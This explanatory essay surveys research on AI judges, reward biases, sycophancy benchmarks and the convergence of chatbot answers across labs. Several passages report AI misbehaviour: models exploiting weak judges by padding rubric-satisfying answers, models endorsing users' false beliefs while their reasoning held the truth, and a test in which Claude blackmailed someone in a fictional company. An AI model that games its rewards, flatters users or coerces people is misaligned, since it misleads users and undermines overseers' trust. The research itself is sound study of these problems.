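A strong AI judge is expensive, so labs have a reason to use a weaker one. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaker judges work well enough on medical, legal and financial tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 AI judges, then had three leading models grade the results. On average, training with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model from Google, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each test, for about 1% of the leading models' grading cost. Several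 of the researchers work for Handshake AI, another vendor.

Random mistakes are fairly harmless, which may explain part of this result. Suppose a judge gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. A good answer then earns 0.8 points on average and a bad one 0.2, so training still pushes the model toward good answers.

Suppose instead that the judge errs only on answers that mention the right topic without making the required claim, and that it always gives those answers the full point. They are easier to write than correct ones, so they become more common, and the judge's error rate rises above the 20% the lab measured beforehand.

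Mahmoud and colleagues saw this pattern with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Before training, it agreed with stronger judges on 82.9% of medical criteria. Early in training, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model being trained had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

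Plesner and colleagues' results also suggest that the kind of error a judge makes matters. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored 0.76 for agreement with the leading models, where 1 is perfect. Yet Gemma was among the best judges to train with, while training with Qwen3 8B left models worse than before. The researchers did not study which errors caused the difference. They also graded the trained models with the same kind of rubric used in training, so a model that padded its answers to satisfy the criteria would have appeared to improve.

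For shared biases, the types of error matter more than the number. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of mistakes in both. The judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, that covered only a related topic, or that they misread as making claims they never made. Both judges come from OpenAI, so this doesn't prove that all AI judges share these weaknesses. If they do, labs could choose different judges and still teach their models to exploit the same weaknesses.

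### When random rewards work

In "Spurious Rewards" (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave out rewards at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard maths test, rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24 points, and rewarding right ones by 29. The random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed to improve Meta's Llama 3 models or Ai2's OLMo 2.

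Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the improvement had to come from the model and the algorithm. The researchers traced it to GRPO's clipping, which favours words that are already likely, so training reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out code, even when it can't run the code, and this habit helps it with maths. Random rewards increased the habit from about 65% of answers to over 90%. Llama and OLMo had no equally useful habit to strengthen.

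Mingqi Wu and colleagues replied that Qwen had probably seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word more than half the time on MATH-500, but never on a newer test. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. Tu and colleagues looked at RLVR more generally and found that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared when they gave the original and trained models the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of the test.

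Both explanations could be true, since random rewards could strengthen both a habit and a memory. In either case, the same code and rewards can improve one lab's model and do nothing for another's, because the labs pretrained their models differently. This also limits the evidence on checks and rubrics, because the studies that found growing overconfidence, padded medical answers and tolerance of cheap judges all trained Qwen models. Repeating them on other companies' base models could show whether these faults are common to RLVR and rubric rewards or partly specific to Qwen.

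## Do models from different labs show the same biases, and is post-training the cause?

Biases in reward models and small training runs matter to users only if they persist in the chatbots that labs release. By then each lab has combined its own data, rewards and corrections, so tests of released models can show which biases remain but reveal much less about what caused them.

### Agreement varies widely, even within one lab

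In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, among other behaviours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved best overall and that sycophancy appeared regularly in Claude models too. Both companies have since replaced these models, and newer tests give comparable rates for more labs.

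In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models with 390 conversations designed to invite sycophancy. In each, an AI model played the user and sent five messages, adapting them to the chatbot's replies. In one conversation, a user anxious about a performance review pressed the chatbot to justify manipulated test data. A second AI model then judged whether the chatbot had given in, flattered the user or recommended more than the evidence supported.

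Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. OpenAI's own models differed widely, with GPT-6-Astra failing 27.4% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 53.8%. That gap is about two-thirds of the whole range, so you can't tell much about how sycophantic a model is from which company made it. The rates are higher than users would normally see, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that made a DeepSeek model fail.

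*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher test that gives the user up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a stubborn user who holds a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road, or who takes a stereotype for granted. A model "collapses" when it states the belief as true in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of 100 questions on which each model collapsed.

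| Model | False beliefs, by turn 5 | False beliefs, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have improved its own score. The false-belief figures include 2 to 8 questions per model on which the model never gave the correct position to begin with.

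The four models fail so often on false beliefs that all four must fail together on at least 28 of the 100 questions, even if their failures overlap as little as possible. For stereotypes, they could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 20 questions. If the models failed independently, we would expect about one joint failure, but their separate failure rates can't show the actual number.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Three of the four models expose some of their reasoning, and in at least half of the collapses with visible reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position. Failures also became much less common when Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, and Kimi K3, the worst model under this instruction, failed 22.3% of the time. But Gemini also became colder, ignoring or misrepresenting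 what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances in 41.8% of the conversations that tested for this, up from 5.5%.

Rankings change from test to test. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which measured sycophancy in the reasoning of models that handle both images and text, Gemini 3 Flash gave way 6.0% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 23.9% and GPT-5.4-Mini 34.0%. Google's models were the most sycophantic in the other two tests, though these were different versions. Older open models differ even more. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a user's objection without a reason changed the model's answer 0.8% of the time for Google's Gemma 2, 10.7% for a Mistral model and 38.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

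Models from all these labs are sycophantic, but to different degrees. This variation is evidence against a uniform bias. It is weaker evidence against a common cause, because the same reward can have very different effects on models that agreed with users at different rates before RLHF.

### Length and confidence vary too

YapBench, a January 2026 benchmark, measures how much longer than necessary chatbots' answers are on more than 300 prompts for which a short answer is best. The typical excess varied about tenfold across 76 models. Some of those models come from labs that penalise length, and the test can't distinguish models that never had a bias toward long answers from models whose labs corrected it.

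One simple measure of a model's confidence is how often it guesses when it could admit that it doesn't know. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 test of short factual questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 61% wrong, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 36% wrong. Several unrelated groups of raters dislike hedging, so a lab that simply followed its raters would probably build a model that guesses. Anthropic's model declined much more often than GPT-4o, whatever its raters preferred. Both models are now old, and declining to answer is only one part of calibration.

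### How alike are open-ended answers?

Similarities between different labs' models may be easier to see on questions with no wrong answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues chose 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and sampled 50 answers to each from 25 models. They turned every answer into an embedding and compared pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

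Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight different models. The researchers do not settle on a cause, but they mention shared data pipelines and contamination from AI-written text as possible causes.

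They also found a way preference training could contribute. When 25 people rated each answer, many answers received similar average ratings. Scores from reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less closely for those answers, so training on these scores could favour some of them for no good reason.

The similarity figures need a better baseline than the one Jiang and colleagues gave, which was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests (about 0.1). *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level taken as a sign of convergence. In the original data, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method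 meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but pairs in the original data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the best-known example. *Artificial Hivemind* described metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. In answers from 43 of its models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving. The models are more uniform than two clusters would suggest, but they may be repeating a human cliché, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Testing this would require giving people the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale but discarded the results because they suspected most of the crowd workers had used AI.

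### One word from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a simpler test that doesn't need embeddings and allows a comparison with people. It asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked just to pick a word. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

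Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how rare it is among the other models' answers:

−log₂( (n + 1) / (N + V) )

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the number of answers they gave, and V is the number of distinct answers. Suppose the other models gave 800 answers and there are 20 distinct ones. An answer they gave 409 times scores 1 bit, because (409 + 1)/(800 + 20) is a half, while an answer no other model gave scores 9.7 bits. A model's score is the average over all its answers, so a low score means it tends to give the same answers as the other models.

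Models from major American labs averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese labs 1.59, so the two groups conform about equally to the common pool. Individual models ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Some of that range comes from randomness in sampling, since Phi-4's score fell to 3.32 when Parikh requested the least random setting.

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples in a study from around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first responses. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the students' first responses. Common human habits may explain which answers models give, but apparently not why they give them so consistently. Human taste could still contribute to that consistency if people prefer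 more conventional answers than they would give themselves. For example, someone who would name a willow might prefer "oak" when rating a chatbot's answer.

### Which stage makes answers alike?

Parikh also ran the census on three series of open models saved after each training stage, scoring each version against the 105 models.

| Average surprisal, in bits | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
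|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT brought by far the largest change. Part of that change is the models learning to answer, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities the base models gave to the pool's top answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, SFT left that share unchanged but gave the favoured answers more probability.

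In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this account by changing the training data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples. The model then favoured particular metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, although none of these metaphors appeared in the fine-tuning data. The data did include 30 metaphors, but they were about other topics and taught the model only the format.

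The researchers then added one new metaphor per topic. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers. When it used the model's sixth choice, the share was 1% to 12%. Absurd food metaphors, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect, and the model still mostly wrote that time is a river.

Base models could also produce these favourites without fine-tuning. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 preferred a thief, so pretraining doesn't give every lab's model the same favourite. However, all three chose a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language.

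Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can reveal or amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong, because five to seven copies of the food metaphor were enough to teach it in their experiment. A lab that trains on a million answers from one rival model could expose its own model to the same habits thousands of times. The researchers also covered only five topics and fine-tuned only one base model. Still, the study is good evidence that a little SFT is enough to bring out convergence that was already there.

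Habits that began in one company's post-training can also reach another company's base model through pretraining, because recent web pages contain many chatbot answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others because it had been trained on more text of this kind.

### What preference training narrows

Enough one-sided training can move a model's default a long way. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. SFT soon made the models choose that side on nearly every new question, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The new questions included ones about work and family, which the training had left out. DPO and RLHF, each tested on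 one model, had a similar effect.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, and weakening the KL penalty increased this effect under both DPO and RLHF. Usually the model could no longer tell which answer expressed the view it was supposed to take. Dierking and colleagues then gave the Llama models a little training in matching answers to views, without asking them to adopt either view. Recognition and instruction-following both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their new default.

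Labs don't train on only one side of a single value, so these results show what the methods can do rather than what happened to Claude or Gemini. In *FIGS*, an instruction to be accurate still greatly reduced sycophancy, which suggests that sycophancy has not become fixed in this way.

Post-training can also make a model less like the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 3.23 bits in Parikh's census, twice the 1.61 bits of an earlier version of V3. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, so the difference comes from later training. The two Olmo 3 7B models that Tang and colleagues tested also share a base. The version trained to reason at length collapsed on 62% of stereotype questions, compared with 44% for the ordinary version, but the two were nearly equal on false beliefs, at 88% and 90%.

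### Where did "delve" come from?

After ChatGPT's release, "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In April 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT had picked up the word through human feedback, from the dialect of the workers who rated its answers. AI companies outsource a lot of rating to African countries, and "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

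Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, of Florida State University, tested several explanations for the increased use of "delve" and 20 other words. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data were responsible. A comparison of models was consistent with a role for RLHF, but in an online experiment, people seemed to react to "delve" differently from the other words. In a 2025 follow-up, they imitated the rating process and found that people systematically preferred versions of a text containing certain overused words.

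This supports human feedback as a cause of the overuse. It does not support the claim that the overuse comes from African raters in particular. Testing that would require raters from different regions to judge the same texts. If people elsewhere also prefer these words, a lab that moved its rating from Nairobi to Ohio would still train models that overuse them.

"Serendipity" seems to have a different history. Parikh asked each stage of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times. The base model never chose "serendipity", but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. Preference training with DPO then reduced it to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. The SFT data includes a set of synthetic examples with a random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. The link between these examples and the model's choice is only a correlation, and the smaller OLMo trained by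 the same group never chose the word. Still, because preference training reduced the quirk, an auditor who saw only the finished models and blamed raters would probably have been wrong.

### Why finished models can't reveal the cause

Any of at least five causes could lead two released models to show the same bias. The table pairs each cause with an experiment that changes only that cause.

| Possible cause | Why models would match | What to change |
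|---|---|---|
| Common web text | Labs pretrain on many of the same pages | Give the same post-training to base models with different corpora |
| Distillation | One lab's model supplies another's training answers | Replace AI-written SFT answers with human ones |
| Common human taste | Unrelated raters prefer the same things | Shuffle the labels on the preference pairs |
| Common benchmarks | Labs release whichever version does best on the same tests | Choose the final version without those tests |
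| Common recipes | Labs use the same algorithm or length penalty | Change the algorithm and keep the data |

Parikh found that models from the same developer share particular rare answers more often than chance would predict. This doesn't settle whether post-training is the cause, because such models usually share pretraining as well as post-training.

Training models with every combination of the five changes would separate the causes. That takes 32 runs, or 16 if the researchers choose them carefully and assume that no three causes interact. Suppose base models A and B agree with false beliefs 30% and 50% of the time after training with one set of raters, and 45% and 65% with another. Then changing the raters adds 15 points for both models, and using B instead of A adds 20 points with either set of raters. If B instead reached 90% with the second set, changing the raters would add 15 points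 for A but 40 for B, so neither cause could explain the result alone.

The runs should also include preference data from two unrelated groups of raters. If a bias appears with both groups but disappears when the labels are shuffled, that would suggest it comes from tastes people share. Each setting needs several random seeds, and the researchers should record which questions each model fails as well as how many.

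An academic group could do this with small open models. The results might not carry over to GPT-6 or Claude. Their developers would have to repeat the most informative runs themselves, but a lab could start by retraining one model without one ingredient.

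## Can developers make their feedback less alike?

A developer can change its feedback without first knowing what makes models alike. It can show raters a wider range of answers, train on principles of its own, or buy its data from different people. Researchers have tested the first two, but so far there are only arguments for the third.

### Raters can only choose what they see

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that hiring more varied raters isn't enough to get more varied feedback, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown.

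Their example is a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. If every answer offered is secular, a religious rater picks the best secular one, and the data record only that choice. More data of the same kind won't help, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two answers' rewards. If both answers are secular, whatever the rater feels about secular answers in general cancels out.

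To find out how often this happens, the researchers compared people's preferences with models' answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers curated the other three by hand so that two took opposite sides on some value and the third was balanced.

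The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy). A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's score was the average of their choices. Then 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. On the curated answers, GPT-4o had matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

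People's scores centred on "balanced" in every country, but substantial numbers of people fell in each of the four corners of the chart. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people at or above both minimums, so someone far more secular than any model still counts as matched. Other choices instead make people look more different from models than they are. The main analysis dropped every case where a person picked Llama's default answer. Each person's score on a scale also rests on only about seven prompts, so scores would have a standard deviation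 of about 0.15 even if everyone chose at random. Some of the human variety is therefore noise, but noise can't explain why 21 models lean towards the same end of each scale.

### Asking for four different answers

Labs usually get the answers for a comparison by sampling a model several times independently. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent samples include at least one only 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Zhang and colleagues measured the same 15% average for traditional answers, and 30% for survival answers. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reliably help, since a model can phrase the same values in many ways.

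Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, where each answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by asking one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although they didn't mention either value in the request.

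The researchers then tested whether models could learn from the new sets. They took prompts from PRISM, the dataset with raters in 75 countries, and paired them with three sets of answers: independent samples from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and Llama's negatively correlated answers. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always prefers one value, such as tradition. Two Llama models learned from each set through example prompts, SFT, DPO and GRPO.

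The models barely moved towards the chosen value when they were trained on answers from either kind of independent sampling. Versions trained on the negatively correlated answers, using SFT, DPO or GRPO, beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. One model asked for variety was therefore more useful than 21 models sampled separately. A lab that buys answers from many companies' models may get much less variety than it expects.

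GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. The comparison between the three versions is fair because the same judge handled all of them, but a consistent artificial rater is easier to learn from than a crowd of people. The experiment therefore shows that these preferences become learnable, but it doesn't measure how well a model would learn them from people.

Meta's researchers collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three negatively correlated answers and one default Llama answer. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the rater's explanation of their choice. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where raters disagree. It is also easier to learn what one person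 likes, because the typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

A developer can still lose this variety in the next step. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular reply to the grieving user and 40% prefer the religious one. A single reward model fitted to all of them scores the secular reply about 0.41 points higher. With β at 0.2, RLHF multiplies the odds of that reply by 7.6, so a model that began by giving each reply half the time ends up giving the secular one 88% of the time. To preserve both preferences, the developer has to do something more, such as adapt the model to each user or train it to match the spread of preferences. Community Alignment is also public, so if many labs each fitted a single reward model to it, their feedback would become more alike.

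Giving raters a wider choice of answers does not remove a preference that most of them share. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study saw cautious answers and still rated them lower. Better options might help where the only cautious answer is vague, because raters could then reward a precise estimate with a stated margin of error. Agreement with the user was weaker in Community Alignment than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, which is encouraging, but its raters and instructions also differed, so the way its answers were sampled may not be the reason.

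### What the labs' written principles ask for

Developers can decide how a model should behave rather than leaving it entirely to raters' choices. Several labs now publish documents that describe the behaviour they want, and they can train models on these directly or use them to instruct raters and AI judges.

Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It shouldn't flatter people, tell white lies, or be vague to avoid controversy. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI likewise asks its models not to flatter users or change the facts to suit how someone phrases a question. On uncertainty, OpenAI has ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

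Two labs could adopt that ranking word for word and still train models that hedge at very different rates, because the ranking doesn't set how many points each answer gets. Suppose a confident right answer scores 2, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong answer −1. If a confident wrong answer scores −2, the model gains nothing by hedging. It does best by answering confidently whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right and declining otherwise. If a confident wrong answer scores −4, the model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%.

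Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which went out for public consultation in September 2026, has a different emphasis. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft focuses on human control and is meant to guide models from 2027, so it can't explain how Microsoft's current models behave. Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) describes bans on resisting shutdown and on hiding reasoning. The ban on hiding reasoning could matter for sycophancy. In Tang and colleagues' tests, models that gave in to a stubborn user often still had the correct position in their reasoning, so a user who could read that reasoning would notice the mismatch.

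Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same goals on flattery and false confidence. If training on their documents works, Claude and ChatGPT should become more alike in this respect, because both would flatter less.

### Do the documents change what models do?

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that made them favor one value over another. The models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in those where they agreed. The study attributes this to contradictions between principles, ambiguous wording and too little detail to tell better answers from worse ones.

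Looking for disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find the passages a developer should rewrite. But the method is worst at finding biases the models share. If all twelve models flatter the user in the same scenario, there is no disagreement to reveal the problem.

The study also found that model families consistently prioritized different values, even when their training objectives were similar. This is evidence against the idea that similar post-training makes models' values uniform. It doesn't show that the written documents caused the differences, because the families differ in many other ways.

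Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, separated the effect of a specification from that of fine-tuning examples. After pretraining, they trained models on synthetic texts discussing a specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could come to hold different values if the specifications in the earlier texts differed. The examples evidently left room for interpretation, and the texts influenced how the models interpreted them. Two labs that bought the same demonstrations from one vendor could therefore still get different models. However, the finding concerns values, and nobody has yet used the method to test whether a passage on uncertainty makes a model hedge more sensibly.

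Anthropic's evidence on its own models is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from taking harmful actions as an agent, such as blackmailing someone in a fictional company. Training on situations similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

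Other training carried over to situations that did not resemble it. Documents about Claude's constitution helped, as did fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and conversations in which Claude advised someone with an ethical dilemma. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves. The best results came from teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or training it on richer descriptions of its character.

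Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a less hopeful summary of Anthropic's experience. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the May report identifies methods that can work and Lindsey describes what usually happens. But together they mean that a published constitution is weak evidence of how a model behaves. A lab could write very distinctive principles and still release a model that flatters people much as other models do, except in the situations it was trained on.

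### Buying from different people

Using a separate pool of raters should remove biases found only in the old pool. It probably wouldn't remove the dislike of hedging, which several unrelated groups share, but it might remove agreement with invalid moral claims, which varied greatly between datasets.

In-house teams give a lab more control over its feedback. Staff can spend an hour checking a claim that a contractor has to judge in minutes, which might make training less likely to reward confident errors. But staff may be a narrower group than the contractors they replace. Rival labs recruit from the same universities and from one another, so moving the work in-house could make raters' tastes more alike across labs.

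Exclusive contracts prevent two labs from training on identical judgments, but the high premium labs pay for them mainly buys an advantage over competitors. If preference data behaves like the data in Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, a second large batch collected by the same vendor under similar instructions would have most of the same biases as the first.

Disclosing suppliers would help outsiders test whether sharing them spreads the same biases, though it wouldn't change any model by itself. The most useful figures would be the share of raters who worked for more than one lab and the number of comparisons the vendor sold twice. Vendors could publish both without naming customers or revealing instructions. They have little commercial reason to, so a large customer or a regulator would probably have to ask for the figures.

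No published test compares a model's sycophancy, answer length or confidence before and after any of these purchasing changes. There is more evidence for editing labels. Reversing the labels on up to 1,000 pairs greatly reduced one reward model's tendency to favor unsafe answers.

### What common methods are good for

Labs that train in similar ways can also use one another's fixes. Removing a division corrects GRPO's length bias, and any lab using the same formula can make that change in an afternoon. If the flaw is in a popular library, one change can fix it for everyone who updates. Some papers kept the division long after the fix came out, but a lab with a wholly private algorithm would have had to find both the flaw and the fix itself.

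Such repairs may become easier to produce. For Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. In all ten categories, it found fixes that improved the target benchmarks without reducing capabilities. Another lab with a similar pipeline could try these fixes, though there is no evidence yet that any has. It should also run audits that the fixes didn't target, given what happened when Anthropic trained Claude on cases close to a test. If many labs adopt the same fix, any harm it does can spread too. For example, a length penalty might make many models more overconfident.

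Making feedback different also doesn't necessarily make it better. A lab could differ from the others by training only on Chatbot Arena's votes, but its model would probably agree with more invalid moral claims. Variety is valuable when people reasonably want different things, such as in how they are comforted after a death. On factual questions, the aim is for every model to be right, and variety helps only by making models less likely to share the remaining errors.

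Making models' errors less alike is less useful if it also makes each model wrong more often. The table compares the earlier example of three models that share a common cause of failure with three independent models that are each wrong twice as often.

| Three models | Each model wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause of failure | 10% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Independent failures | 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
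| Independent failures, weaker models | 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% |

The weaker models rarely all fail together, so someone who consults all three and investigates every disagreement will miss fewer errors than with the models whose failures share a cause. But someone who trusts the majority will get almost twice as many wrong answers with the weaker models, and so will the much larger number of people who ask only one chatbot.
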